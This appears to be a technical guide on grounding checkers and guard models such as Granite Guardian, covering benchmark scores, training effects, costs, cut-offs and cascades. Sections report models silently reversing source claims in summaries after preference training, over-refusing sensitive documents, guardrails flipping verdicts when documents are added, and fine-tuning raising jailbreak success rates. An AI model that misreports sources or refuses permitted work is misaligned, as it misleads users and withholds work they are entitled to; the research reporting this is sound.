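score_safe = Σ exp(LL(s)), summed over s in S_k

The program looks at the k = 20 most likely first tokens. U_k contains those with "yes" in them and S_k those with "no", ignoring capital letters and spaces. Since exp(LL(u)) is simply the probability of token u, each score is a sum of probabilities. The paper then applies a softmax to the logarithms of the two scores, which amounts to dividing one by their total:

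p(risk) = score_unsafe / (score_unsafe + score_safe)

Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 60%, "yes" 10%, "No" 25% and unrelated words the remaining 5%. Then p(risk) = 0.70 / 0.95 ≈ 74%. Counting only the exact spellings "Yes" and "No" would give 71%. A high score means the claim is probably unsupported, so the value to compare with a dedicated checker's score is 1 − p(risk).

IBM trained the model by fine-tuning the 2- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Granite 3.0 Instruct to label prompts in this format correctly. These instruction-tuned models were a better starting point than the base models. Padhi and colleagues suspect that the instruction-tuned models' earlier safety training helped them distinguish desirable from undesirable outcomes. But instruction-tuned models are also better at following written definitions, which may be the simpler explanation.

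### How well it checked claims in 2024

Padhi and colleagues used nine datasets from TRUE, an older benchmark of summaries, dialogue replies and paraphrases, to test how well Granite Guardian judges grounding. They compared its AUC with that of three dedicated checkers.

| Model | Parameters | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 7 billion | 0.873 |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 8B | 8 billion | 0.854 |
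| WeCheck | 0.4 billion | 0.850 |
| ANLI-T5-11B | 11 billion | 0.815 |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 2B | 2 billion | 0.800 |

(Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B is the model listed as MiniCheck 7B in earlier tables.)

The larger Granite Guardian came second, which is a good result for a model also trained to detect nine other risks, but its lead over WeCheck is too small to mean much. Some datasets have fewer than 250 examples, so each average is uncertain by roughly 0.01 either way. The smaller Granite Guardian came last, behind a dedicated checker with a fifth as many parameters. Covering many risks may lower a small model's scores more than a large one's, though the two models also had different training data.

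Granite Guardian 8B had the best score on three datasets, two of dialogue replies and one of news summaries. It also scored 0.880 on PAWS, a set of sentence pairs that share most of their words but may differ in meaning. This suggests that the model does more than match words.

Its lowest score was 0.719 on MNBM, a set of one-sentence news summaries. WeCheck scored 0.830 on the same set, and MiniCheck scored 0.817. This may be partly because the short answers in IBM's training data look more like dialogue than like these summaries.

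### What a shared template gains and costs

A developer can run one model to judge both safety and grounding, instead of two. On a combined set of harmful and harmless messages, the 8-billion-parameter Granite Guardian had an AUC of 0.871, compared with 0.841 for the best Llama Guard model and 0.772 for the best ShieldGemma. A developer can also try a new rule by writing it in plain words, without collecting data or retraining the model.

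Granite Guardian checks a response against one definition at a time, so screening for both general harm and grounding takes two runs. Llama Guard can check its whole list of categories in one run.

The result also depends heavily on the definition the developer supplies. In Google's test, the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma reached an F1 of 0.821 on 1,680 texts that OpenAI had labelled for harm, using OpenAI's definitions of each kind of harm and the best possible cut-off. In IBM's test on the same texts, the same model scored 0.234. IBM had given it only the "dangerous content" policy, although the texts also included hate, harassment and sexual content, and had not adjusted the cut-off. Much of ShieldGemma's poor showing against Granite Guardian therefore comes from how IBM ran it.

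The word "harmful" in the template may be a problem for grounding. A wrong date for a film screening isn't harmful in the ordinary sense, so training has to teach the model that "harmful" means whatever the definition describes.

A guard model could also make the opposite mistake. If a summary accurately repeats the details of a stabbing from a news article, the correct answer to the grounding question is "No", however violent the content. A model that confused grounding with safety would flag the summary anyway.

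Padhi and colleagues didn't test for this confusion, and they didn't train a version on the grounding data alone to see whether that version would do better. A developer can test for the confusion by running the grounding check on accurate summaries of violent or otherwise unpleasant documents.

### What versions 3.3 and 4.1 changed

For each request, developers can choose whether version 3.3 (2025) and version 4.1 (April 2026) write out their reasoning before the verdict, as in the film example, or return only "yes" or "no".

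Version 4.1 was no more accurate at detecting harm with reasoning (F1 of 0.78) than without it (0.79). The reasoning is mainly useful for showing a person which part of a claim the model flagged. But IBM Research's *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B*, the model's documentation page, warns that the reasoning may not be faithful to how the model reached its verdict.

The prompt for version 4.1 no longer mentions harm. It asks whether the text "meets the criteria", so the meaning of "yes" depends on how the developer words the criterion. IBM's grounding criterion describes an ungrounded text, so the film claim still gets a "yes". If a developer instead wrote "The document supports every statement in the response", the correct output for the film claim would be "no".

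This matters because version 4.1 is meant to handle many more user-written criteria. The 2024 model accepted custom risk definitions, but the newer one can also check requirements unrelated to risk. In one of IBM's examples, the criterion is that each line of a poem starts with a capital letter, and the model outputs "no" because the fourth line doesn't.

IBM Research measured this ability on two benchmarks. IFEval has requirements such as putting the whole response in quotation marks, while InfoBench has questions such as whether the places in a list are in the United States. The table gives balanced accuracy, using the human labels for InfoBench.

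| Model | IFEval | InfoBench |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.3, no reasoning | 45.8% | 53.5% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3, with reasoning | 40.4% | 36.6% |
| Granite 4.1 8B, prompted only | 56.9% | 60.2% |
| Granite Guardian 4.1, no reasoning | 84.4% | 70.6% |
| Granite Guardian 4.1, with reasoning | 82.7% | 68.8% |

Version 3.3 did no better than chance on these requirements, and clearly worse than chance when it reasoned first. The score of 36.6% suggests that it often gave the opposite of the right answer. Its training had linked "yes" to problems, while in these tests "yes" meant the response was fine. Output formatting errors could also have lowered the score.

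IBM made Granite Guardian 4.1 from Granite 4.1 8B, so the last three rows show that guard training added a lot, at least for this kind of requirement. IBM Research doesn't report the same comparison for grounding.

Granite Guardian can also check tool calls, in which a chatbot uses another program to do something. In an example from IBM, a user asks for the first 15 comments on a video. The chatbot sends the video's number under the name "video_id", but the program requires the name "aweme_id". Granite Guardian flags the call with a "yes". This is close to a grounding check, with the user's request and the tool's description taking the place of the document.

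Tool-call checks predate version 3.3, as the conference paper of April 2025 already lists them. On a benchmark of tool calls, balanced accuracy rose from 64% for version 3.1 to 74% for version 3.3 and 79% for version 4.1, with the two newer versions run without reasoning.

IBM trained and tested all these versions only on English, and it advises users to test their own criteria before relying on them.

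### Other ways to combine the two checks

IBM's *Granite Guardian Library* offers the checks as four add-ons to Granite 4.0 Micro, a small general-purpose model. Each is a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes what a model does without altering its original weights. Together they cover safety, factual accuracy and compliance with policies. One, Guardian Core, judges harm, grounding and tool calls, much like the full Granite Guardian.

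Adapters let a developer keep one base model in memory and add the weights for each job when needed. Training separate adapters for safety and grounding could also help if the two jobs interfere with each other, because the same weights don't have to learn both.

The decision models that score highest on LLM-AggreFact can also judge both safety and grounding, in separate requests. The developer writes the question for each request, so a grounding check doesn't have to describe an unsupported claim as harmful.

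A developer can also use Llama Guard or ShieldGemma to check for harm and a separate, dedicated model to check grounding. The developer has to maintain two models, but can replace either one, or change its cut-off, without affecting the other.

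## What safety training does to grounding accuracy

Granite Guardian learned to judge harm and grounding from one mixed set of training data, so its scores can't show whether the safety examples helped its grounding accuracy, hurt it or made no difference. Researchers would have to train the same model with and without those examples to find out. No published study seems to have done this for checking claims against documents.

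"Safety training" can mean either training a guard model to judge whether a text is harmful or training a chatbot to write harmless replies, sometimes by refusing. The two may affect grounding accuracy differently.

### The experiment that would settle it

The experiment needs one base model and four versions of it:

| | No grounding data | Grounding data |
|---|---|---|
| No safety data | A: the untuned model | B: a dedicated checker |
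| Safety data | C: an ordinary guard model | D: a guard model like Granite Guardian |

All four versions would judge the same claims with the same prompt. C − A is the effect of safety data on a model with no grounding training. D − B is its effect on a model that also learns grounding. D − B matters more to someone choosing a guard model.

Suppose A scored 70%, B 77%, C 73% and D 77%. Safety data would then have added three points on its own, perhaps by teaching the model how to give yes-or-no verdicts, but nothing once the model had grounding data.

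B and D would need the same grounding examples. D's training set would still be larger, so B should get some unrelated yes-or-no examples to make up the difference. The researchers should train each version several times, because two runs on the same data can give different scores. An effect of two points would probably be detectable on LLM-AggreFact, but an effect of half a point would fall within the margin of error.

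Existing results fill only a few of the cells. The before-and-after tests of Qwen3 4B by Bergeron and colleagues and of Llama 3.1 8B by Seo and colleagues cover A and B. IBM Research's reported scores for Granite Guardian cover only D, and none of these sources covers C.

IBM Research tested the untuned Granite 4.1 8B on custom criteria but doesn't report its LLM-AggreFact score, which would be easy to obtain. That score would show how much guard training as a whole changes grounding accuracy, though it wouldn't separate the effect of the safety data from that of the grounding data.

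Padhi and colleagues suggest that earlier safety training gave instruction-tuned models a head start, but they don't say whether it helped the models judge grounding or judge harm, so their suggestion doesn't settle the question either.

### Four versions of Granite Guardian

The closest evidence on guard models comes from comparing releases of Granite Guardian. The table gives IBM Research's scores for the models when they don't write out their reasoning. The safety column combines ten tests of harmful prompts and responses.

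| Version | Grounding (LLM-AggreFact, balanced accuracy) | Safety (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 8B | 70.9% | 0.79 |
| 3.2 5B | 66.5% | 0.78 |
| 3.3 8B | 76.1% | 0.81 |
| 4.1 8B | 76.0% | 0.79 |

Grounding accuracy varied by almost ten points, while the safety score varied by only 0.03. IBM was therefore able to greatly improve grounding without losing accuracy on safety.

But a safety score doesn't measure how much safety training a model had. Two versions could score 0.79 after very different amounts of training, and IBM doesn't publish the amount for each version. Some of the tests also leave little room for scores to improve. All four versions scored at least 0.99 on SimpleSafetyTests, which has 100 harmful prompts and no harmless ones, so a model that flagged everything would get a perfect score.

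Several other things changed between versions. Version 4.1 has a newer base model than the first Granite Guardian, which could improve grounding by itself. Versions 3.3 and 4.1 were also trained to reason before answering, which may have helped even when the reasoning is turned off.

IBM made version 3.2 smaller by removing layers from an 8-billion-parameter model. Its safety score was only 0.01 lower than version 3.1's, but its grounding accuracy was 4.4 points lower, and on RAGTruth it fell from 76.8% to 63.0%. IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* says the change made the model 1.4 times faster "without any loss in accuracy", which is nearly true for safety but not for grounding. Removing layers may harm grounding more than the detection of harmful text, because grounding requires comparing a claim with a long document. Developers who shrink a guard model should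 therefore test it again on both tasks.

The grounding data probably changed too. More than half of the improvement from version 3.1 to 3.3 came from two sets of news summaries. Accuracy rose from 57.0% to 73.8% on AggreFact-XSum and from 53.2% to 66.9% on AggreFact-CNN. Version 3.1 was little better than chance on both. New training examples that resembled summaries would explain this pattern better than new safety data would. However, IBM says only that it added synthetic data to improve detection of several risks, including hallucination.

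### Good joint scores don't show that safety data helps

On the public leaderboard, version 3.3 scores 76.5%, which matches IBM's own result with reasoning turned on. The table compares it with other models of similar size.

| Model | Training | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | General-purpose, zero-shot | 70.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | Safety and grounding | 70.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | Safety and grounding | 76.5% |
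| MiniCheck 7B | Grounding only | 77.4% |

Version 3.3 beats the Llama model on all eleven datasets and MiniCheck 7B on six. Its average is 0.9 points below MiniCheck's, a gap within the margin of error. Most of that gap comes from WiCE, where version 3.3 scores 76.6% and MiniCheck 83.0%. An 8-billion-parameter model can therefore learn to detect many kinds of harm and still check claims about as well as a dedicated checker of similar size.

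Version 3.1 was also trained on both kinds of data, but it did no better than a general-purpose Llama model that had no training for the task, so including grounding data doesn't guarantee good results.

We still don't know what version 3.3 would have scored without its safety data. A score of 79% would mean the safety data lowered its result by about 2.5 points, while 74% would mean the data raised it by the same amount. The published scores fit either possibility. The six-point lead over Llama doesn't show which is right, because the two are built on different base models and grounding data alone could produce a lead of that size.

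### Does one kind of judging improve another?

Granite Guardian shows little sign that learning to make one kind of judgement improves the others, which is how safety data might help grounding. Version 3.3 was trained on harm, grounding and tool calls, but mostly did no better than chance on custom criteria. On the version of InfoBench with labels from GPT-4, it scored 58.5%, while Granite 4.1 8B scored 65.6% with prompting alone. Granite 4.1 is a newer model, so guard training may not explain the whole difference.

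Version 4.1 did far better than version 3.3 on custom criteria, but its grounding accuracy was almost the same.

Version 4.1 is also good at choosing the best of several answers to maths, coding and instruction-following problems. It scored 70.3 on the JETTS benchmark, where the best of the four other judges in IBM's comparison scored 68.7 and perfect choices would have scored 81.5. Guard training hasn't ruined its ability to recognize correct work, but IBM gives no score for the untuned Granite model, so we can't tell whether the training helped.

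Learning to behave safely may not even teach a model to judge safety. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification*, tested reasoning models before and after training them to give safe answers. Before this training, the models answered prompts designed to trick them into giving harmful replies, and Llama Guard 3 labelled each reply safe or unsafe. The researchers then asked each model to judge the same replies.

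Training made the models' own answers much safer. But a model based on Llama 8B became steadily worse at judging safety, and one based on Qwen 7B stayed close to random guessing. The labels came from another guard model, so some of the apparent mistakes may have been reasonable disagreements.

Training in the other direction worked better. After training on about 6,000 examples of judging whether an answer was safe, models gave safer answers themselves, even to unfamiliar kinds of trick prompts. These experiments measured safety judgement rather than grounding, but they suggest that a chatbot's good behaviour is weak evidence that it can judge anything, including whether a document supports a claim.

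### Documents can change a safety verdict

A combined guard model must handle documents as well as messages. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested how harmless documents in a prompt affect safety verdicts. The study added five Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful requests and ran them through three versions of Llama Guard and two general-purpose models from OpenAI.

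On average, the documents changed 10.9% of the verdicts on requests, although the requests were the same. About 72% of those changes went from right to wrong. The worst model, Llama Guard 4, changed its verdict on 24% of requests. When the models judged chatbots' replies, 8.4% of verdicts changed, and in a hand-checked sample of 150 changes, 64% went from right to wrong.

Adding one document was enough to cause most of the problem. Asking the OpenAI models to reason more, or telling the guards about the added documents in the prompt, helped only slightly.

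This study also measured safety judgement, not grounding. It didn't include Granite Guardian, which was trained on documents and so might be less easily confused by them. A developer can reduce the risk by including the documents in the grounding check but not in the safety check.

### How preference training affects sensitive content

There is stronger evidence that training chatbots to behave well can make them less faithful to a source. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, asked models to summarize 940 pairs of documents. The documents in each pair used the same template but made conflicting claims, one of which models tend to believe. For example, one might report that a vaccine is safe and the other that it is dangerous. A good summary reports the document's claim in either case, and may add a separate disclaimer.

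The main measure is the difference in how often the summaries are faithful:

FaithGap = faithful summaries of documents the model agrees with (%) − faithful summaries of documents it disagrees with (%)

A model that reported every source accurately would have a gap of zero. All 22 models and training checkpoints had a positive gap, from 3.8 to 32.3 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest.

The researchers could measure the gap at different stages of training for two families of open models. These stages include supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and direct preference optimization (DPO), in which it learns from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected.

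| Model | Gap after SFT | Gap after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B | 6.3 points | 26.1 points |
| Tulu-3 70B | 4.2 points | 31.2 points |
| OLMo-3 7B | 5.0 points | 11.3 points |

DPO also made the errors harder to notice. On safety-related topics, Tulu-3 70B reversed the source's claim without any warning to the reader in 6.2% of summaries after SFT and 46.9% after DPO.

Zahraei and colleagues suggest that preference data penalizes faithful summaries of harmful claims, and that models then generalize this to other claims. But safety data can't be the whole explanation. A version of Tulu-3 8B that had SFT without safety data had a gap of 3.8 points, 2.5 points smaller than the ordinary SFT version's. Each figure is uncertain by about two points, so this difference could be chance. In a separate training run without safety data, the gap was 8.7 points after SFT and about 20 points after DPO.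 Preference training seems to encourage models to correct claims they judge false, even without safety data.

Preference training doesn't have to reduce faithfulness. Bergeron and colleagues also trained their checker on preferred and rejected answers, and its grounding accuracy rose because the preferred answers were meant to be correct judgements of the document.

### Would a checker make the same mistake?

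A model that refuses to repeat a dangerous claim in a summary might still answer correctly when asked whether a document contains it. Zahraei and colleagues used Qwen2.5 32B to judge whether the summaries were faithful, and they report high agreement for its verdicts (a kappa of 0.952, where 1 is perfect). This suggests that an ordinary instruction-tuned model can judge faithfulness on sensitive topics, at least with detailed instructions.

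Safety-trained chatbots such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet also check the ordinary claims in LLM-AggreFact well, but testing on such claims may miss problems that occur only with harmful or disputed content.

The paired documents could directly test whether a checker confuses truth with support. A researcher would give the checker each document with its central claim, which the document always supports, and see whether it accepted the claims it judged true more often than the others. The researcher would also have to swap the claims between the two documents in each pair, because a checker that always answered "supported" would otherwise get a perfect score.

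This test would be worth running both with and without written reasoning, because reasoning often helps with ordinary claims but made some models less faithful to sources they disagreed with. The gap for Llama 3.1 70B grew from 26.1 to 40.7 points when the model was prompted to reason before summarizing.

### Refusals and political claims

Some models refuse to process sensitive documents. In the summarizing experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 46.6% of the safety-related documents that it disagreed with, and reversed the claim without warning in only 1.3%. Refusals are easier to handle than unannounced reversals because a developer can see them and send the document to a person.

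Refusals can still distort a checker's results if the software counts every reply other than "yes" as "unsupported", so developers should count them separately. Suppose a checker refuses to judge 47% of claims on a sensitive topic, whether supported or unsupported, and is right about 80% of each kind when it does answer. It would then accept only 42% of the supported claims and reject 89% of the unsupported ones, so its balanced accuracy would fall from 80% to 66%. This is only an illustration, since a model may refuse to judge a claim much less often than it refuses to summarize one.

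Preference training could also give a checker a political slant, for example if the people who chose the preferred answers leaned one way. Zahraei and colleagues found little sign of this in summaries. Their documents included political, historical and moral claims on which the models had no firm belief. With a plain prompt, every model summarized at least 86.6% of these documents faithfully, and the gap between paired versions was close to zero.

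When asked to reason first, Claude Sonnet was an exception. Its rate of faithful summaries on these topics fell to 30.7%, mainly because it described the documents as fictional or hypothetical. That would be a serious problem in a summary of a political speech, though it isn't evidence of a slant towards one side. To test a checker for slant, a developer could pair equally well-supported claims from opposing parties and compare how often the checker accepts each side's claims.

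### What grounding training may do to safety

Training a chatbot to stick to the facts may weaken its refusals. According to *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025), some attention heads, the parts of a model that pass information between words, are involved in both hallucination and refusal. Training that suppresses these heads to reduce hallucination can therefore make the model more likely to answer harmful requests. The paper suggests that this may also explain why fine-tuning on harmless data often makes models less safe.

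The effect of fine-tuning on safety depends heavily on the data. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs*, fine-tuned Llama-3 on several harmless datasets and then attacked it with 5,000 disguised harmful questions. Before fine-tuning, 36.7% of the attacks succeeded. Training on medical questions and answers raised that rate to 95.8%, while training on a dataset about Singapore's culture lowered it to 29.0%. Rewriting the medical answers as neatly formatted lists, without changing their meaning, reduced the success rate from 95.8% to 70.3%.

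Neither study trained a model to check claims, so grounding data could have a different effect. Weaker refusals don't matter in a checker that only answers "yes" or "no", but a developer who fine-tunes one model both to talk to users and to check its own answers needs to test its refusals again after the grounding training.

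## Choosing and running a checker

A developer choosing a checker needs to know whether there is a document to check against, how long and complex that document is, how many claims need checking, whether a missed error is worse than a false alarm, and whether anyone will want a reason for the verdict. The first two considerations can rule out a model whatever it costs, so they come first.

### The document

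If there is no document to check against, finding one usually matters more than the choice of model. Current models can still judge many claims correctly without one. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) asked six models, without giving them a source, whether 1,621 responses contradicted real-world facts. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper relative of GPT-6 Astra, had a balanced accuracy of 81.6%, and the best decision model, Perplexity's Decider, had 78.9%. But most of the responses came from a dataset in which GPT-4o had planted the errors, and no model can check a claim about a company's internal report from its training alone.

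For short documents and simple claims, almost any of the better checkers is good enough, so the choice can be based on price. Long documents are harder to check. When Hobbs and Hinson sorted the test claims in LLM-AggreFact by document length, one of their decision models had a balanced accuracy of 80.2% on documents under 200 words and 74.7% on those of 800 words or more. Each length band has a different mix of datasets, so length may not be the only cause. A large general-purpose model is the safer choice for long summaries and for claims that involve tables, arithmetic or several steps of reasoning.

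### What a response costs

The short biographies mentioned at the start needed 130 to 205 checks each. The table shows what that costs with different checkers.

| Checker | 1,000 checks | One biography |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $8.93 | $1.16 to $1.83 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $1.79 | $0.23 to $0.37 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.09 | 1.2 to 1.8 cents |
| Jev | $0.05 | 0.6 to 1.0 cents |
| MiniCheck (770 million parameters) | $0.02 | 0.2 to 0.4 cents |

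The Astra and Jev figures come from Do Rosario and Atef, whose checks with Astra averaged 843 input tokens and 10 output tokens. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Astra. The Sol and Luna rows use OpenAI's prices for those models and the same token counts. Choosing by price alone is risky. In tests by Liu and colleagues on answers and summaries from RAGTruth, Luna had a balanced accuracy of 64.0%, compared with 82.5% for Jev.

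The last row is a 2024 figure. *MiniCheck* reports that the model checked about 13,000 claims for $0.24 on a graphics processor (GPU) costing $0.80 an hour, while GPT-4 cost $107, or about $8.30 per 1,000 claims. Checking with a frontier model therefore costs about as much now as it did in 2024.

A GPU costs the same whether it is busy or idle. At $0.80 an hour, running one all day costs $19.20, enough to buy about 400,000 checks from Jev. Below that daily volume, a developer would need a reason other than cost to host a small checker, such as keeping documents private.

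Granite Guardian is free to use under an open licence, and IBM gives no price per check, so the cost is mainly computing time. An older checker with 11 billion parameters cost $7.39 to run on the same 13,000 claims, or about 57 cents per 1,000. Granite Guardian has 8 billion parameters and should cost somewhat less on similar hardware if it doesn't write out its reasoning. A company that already runs it for safety doesn't have to set up a second model, but still needs the computing time for fact-checking. Granite Guardian can screen a whole biography for harm in one run, but checking the biography's facts separately takes at least 130 more runs.

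When all the sentences of a summary are checked against the same document, an expensive model can judge them in a single call to save money. In *MiniCheck*, this cut GPT-4's cost on the TofuEval datasets from $16.70 to $6.72 and changed its accuracy on each dataset by less than a point.

Caching also reduces costs. OpenAI charges $12.50 per million tokens to store text from a prompt and $1 per million to reuse it. Sending a 2,000-token document to Astra 30 times costs $0.60 at the normal rate, while storing it once and reusing it 29 times costs about $0.08. The document has to come before the claim in the prompt, because only an identical opening can be reused.

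Speed may matter as much as price. At the response times that Liu and colleagues measured on RAGTruth, 205 checks in a row would take about a minute with Jev and almost seven minutes with Sol. Running the checks in parallel would shorten both times.

### How many flags are right

Suppose a chatbot makes 1,000 claims and 50 are unsupported. A checker accepts 89% of supported claims and catches 67% of unsupported ones, rates typical of the decision models in GauntletScore. It correctly flags 0.67 × 50 ≈ 34 claims and wrongly flags 0.11 × 950 ≈ 104, so about a quarter of its 138 flags are right.

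The table compares this permissive checker with a stricter one that, like the frontier model in GauntletScore, accepts 79.7% of supported claims and catches 79.5% of unsupported ones.

| Checker | Unsupported claims in 1,000 | Flags | Correct flags | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 50 | 138 | 34 (24%) | 16 |
| Strict | 50 | 233 | 40 (17%) | 10 |
| Permissive | 300 | 278 | 201 (72%) | 99 |
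| Strict | 300 | 381 | 239 (63%) | 61 |

Balanced accuracy is 78.0% in both rows for the permissive checker and 79.6% in both rows for the strict one. It doesn't depend on how common errors are, so it can't show that most flags are wrong in the first case and right in the second.

It also can't show which checker to buy. With 50 unsupported claims, switching to the strict checker catches about six more errors and adds 88 false alarms. The switch is worthwhile only if a missed error does more than 14 times as much harm as a false alarm. With 300 unsupported claims, the switch catches about 38 more errors and adds 65 false alarms, so it is worthwhile if a missed error does more than 1.7 times as much harm.

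Checkers with similar balanced accuracy can make very different errors. On RAGTruth, Decider and GPT-6 Sol both had a balanced accuracy of about 82.7%, but Decider missed 31.5% of the faulty responses and wrongly flagged 3.2% of the sound ones, while Sol missed 5.9% and wrongly flagged 28.8%. If 5% of responses were faulty, about half of Decider's flags would be correct, compared with 15% of Sol's.

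A developer needs to know roughly how often their own system makes errors. Hobbs and Hinson cite a leaderboard run by the company Vectara, on which the newest models from four leading companies hallucinated in 6.5% to 19.2% of their document summaries as of October 2026. The rate per claim should be lower, since a summary contains several claims. A system whose searches often fail could have a much higher rate.

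The number of flags gives a rough estimate:

share unsupported = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

For the permissive checker, this gives an estimated share of unsupported claims of (13.8% − 11%) / (67% − 11%) = 5%. But if its false alarm rate were really 13%, the same 138 flags would give only 1.5%. Labelling a random sample by hand is more reliable.

### Setting the cut-off

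The same labelled sample can be used to choose a cut-off score:

1. Draw claims at random from the system's own output, and have two people label each one against its document without seeing the checker's verdict.
2. Run the checker on all of them and save the scores.
3. For each possible cut-off, work out a, the share of supported claims accepted, and c, the share of unsupported claims caught.
4. Choose the cut-off with the lowest expected cost on half of the sample, then measure a and c again on the other half.

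The expected cost per claim is

π(1 − c)M + (1 − π)(1 − a)F

where π is the share of claims that are unsupported, M is the cost of missing an error and F is the cost of a false alarm.

The number of unsupported claims in a sample usually limits how precise the results are. With 50 of them, the catch rate is uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way, and with 200 by about 6.5. If only 5% of claims are unsupported, finding 50 takes about 1,000 labels. A developer can save work by labelling a larger share of the claims with low scores, but then has to weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

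Measuring on separate claims matters because a cut-off looks better on the claims used to choose it than on new ones. The two-model system that Do Rosario and Atef tuned scored 75.8% on the claims used for tuning and 74.1% on claims left out. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026) describes the same precaution for a judge's prompt, which the researchers adjusted on 540 hand-labelled items before a final check on another 108 that they had set aside.

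How much tuning the cut-off helps depends on the checker. In *MiniCheck*, choosing a cut-off for each dataset raised the average from 74.7% to 75.1% for the 770-million-parameter MiniCheck, from 70.4% to 72.2% for AlignScore, and from 62.1% to 71.3% for SummaC-CV, an older small checker. According to LLM-AggreFact, frontier models gain little. One likely reason is that their scores are extreme. When asked to state its own probabilities, GPT-6 Sol gave a confidence of at least 90% for 88% of its decisions, including 69% of its errors.

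These gains are in balanced accuracy. A developer for whom one kind of error is much worse may gain more from moving the cut-off.

If the scores were accurate probabilities, the developer would not need to search for a cut-off. They would flag any claim whose probability of being supported was below M / (M + F), which is 93% if a missed error is 14 times as bad as a false alarm. *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs* (Valentin, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes a production system that adjusts its raw scores towards such probabilities before using them, but that adjustment also needs labelled examples.

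### Panels of cheap judges

Several cheap models together might match an expensive one. Hobbs and Hinson describe RAIM, a 2026 method by Onofri and Di Pietro that combines ten open models of 4 to 9 billion parameters. A logistic regression fitted on labelled examples weights each model's output. On eight benchmarks, RAIM scored about 2.9 points below a frontier model at about 1/64 of the price.

At Astra's price, the frontier model would have cost about 14 cents per 1,000 claims, roughly three times as much as Jev. Jev trailed Astra by only 0.6 points in Do Rosario and Atef's test, though the margin of error was wide and the test used different claims. A single decision model may therefore be better value, unless the developer wants to run everything on their own hardware.

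Panels often disappoint because their members make the same mistakes. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth about

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.42 between frontier models from different companies, so by this formula six of them count as about 1.9. The paper reports almost the same figure, and adding five open models raised it to 3.8, because their errors were different. The task was choosing the better of two answers, so the exact figures may not apply to grounding.

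Combining judges also helped little in tests on hallucinations. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) found that several judges together did no better than the best one alone. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, a majority vote of three decision models gained about a point at detecting factual errors without a source, but did worse than the best single model on RAGTruth.

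### Cascades

A cascade sends every claim to a cheap model and only some to a second model. To simulate one, do Rosario and Atef had Jev judge every claim and replaced its verdict with Astra's whenever Jev's confidence was below a cut-off. As a control, they sent Astra a similar share of claims chosen at random.

| | Claims sent to Astra | Cost per 1,000 | Balanced accuracy | Unsupported claims let through |
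|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | None | $0.05 | 73.3% | 23.2% |
| Random choice | 30.9% | $2.81 | 73.4% | not reported |
| Cascade | 29.9% | $2.92 | 74.1% | 19.2% |
| Astra alone | All | $8.93 | 73.8% | 14.1% |

The cascade cost a third as much as Astra, but so did choosing at random which claims to send to Astra, so the saving came from sending Astra fewer claims, not from using Jev's confidence to choose them. The differences in accuracy are all within the margin of error. The cascade probably let more unsupported claims through than Astra did. It cost 61 times as much as Jev alone for a gain of 0.8 points, which could be chance.

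Jev's confidence may still help in choosing which claims to send to Astra. Choosing by confidence beat choosing at random by 0.7 to 2.5 points at all six shares of claims the researchers tried, but 495 claims were too few to confirm the advantage or settle the cut-off. In 1,000 fits on different parts of the sample, one setting came out best 669 times and another 253 times. The first would send 17% of claims to Astra and the second 65%.

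Liu and colleagues had better results with a cascade made only of decision models. Decider first judged 2,675 responses from RAGTruth, and Jev then judged those where Decider's confidence was lowest. The cascade reached 84.6%, two points above Decider alone and 1.9 above GPT-6 Sol, at less than 4% of Sol's cost. The researchers chose the models and their order using the same responses, so the result is somewhat too high. When they used separate responses to choose what share to pass to Jev, the scores fell by at most half a point.

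A cascade can't fix mistakes that the second model repeats. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at 84 answers that Jev had graded wrongly but confidently. Three general-purpose models repeated Jev's grade in at least 96% of their verdicts. Grading against a rubric is a different task from checking claims, but Jev and Astra also shared many mistakes on LLM-AggreFact.

When errors are rare, a developer could send only the flagged claims to the expensive model. In the earlier example, rechecking 138 flags out of 1,000 claims with Astra would cost about $1.23. If the two models' mistakes were independent, a second model as strict as the one in the table would clear about 83 of the 104 false alarms and wrongly clear seven of the 34 real errors. Since models share mistakes, it would probably clear fewer false alarms and fewer real errors than that. The second check could not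 recover the 16 errors that the first model missed.

### Explaining a verdict

MiniCheck and the decision models don't give reasons for their verdicts, while Granite Guardian and general-purpose models can.

Explaining every verdict is expensive because output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens on Astra. A 100-token reason adds half a cent to a check that otherwise costs about 0.9 cents. Explaining only the 138 claims flagged in every 1,000 would add about 70 cents to the cost of rechecking them. But the second model would write these explanations, so they might not give the first model's reason for flagging a claim.

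### Checks during use

A checker that did well on the labelled sample can still fail later, so a developer should watch for several signs of trouble.

The easiest warning sign to notice is that the checker accepts nearly everything. With 5% of claims unsupported, the permissive checker should accept about 86% of claims, and even a perfect one would accept only 95%. If it accepts 99%, either the chatbot has improved or the checker is missing errors. Reading accepted claims at random is a slow way to find out, because only about two in 100 would be wrong. A quicker way is to take 50 claims that people have confirmed, change one date, name or number in each, and run them again. The checker should catch about the same share of errors as it did in the labelled sample. Planted errors are often easier to spot than natural ones, so a poor result is stronger evidence that the checker is failing than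 a good result is that it works.

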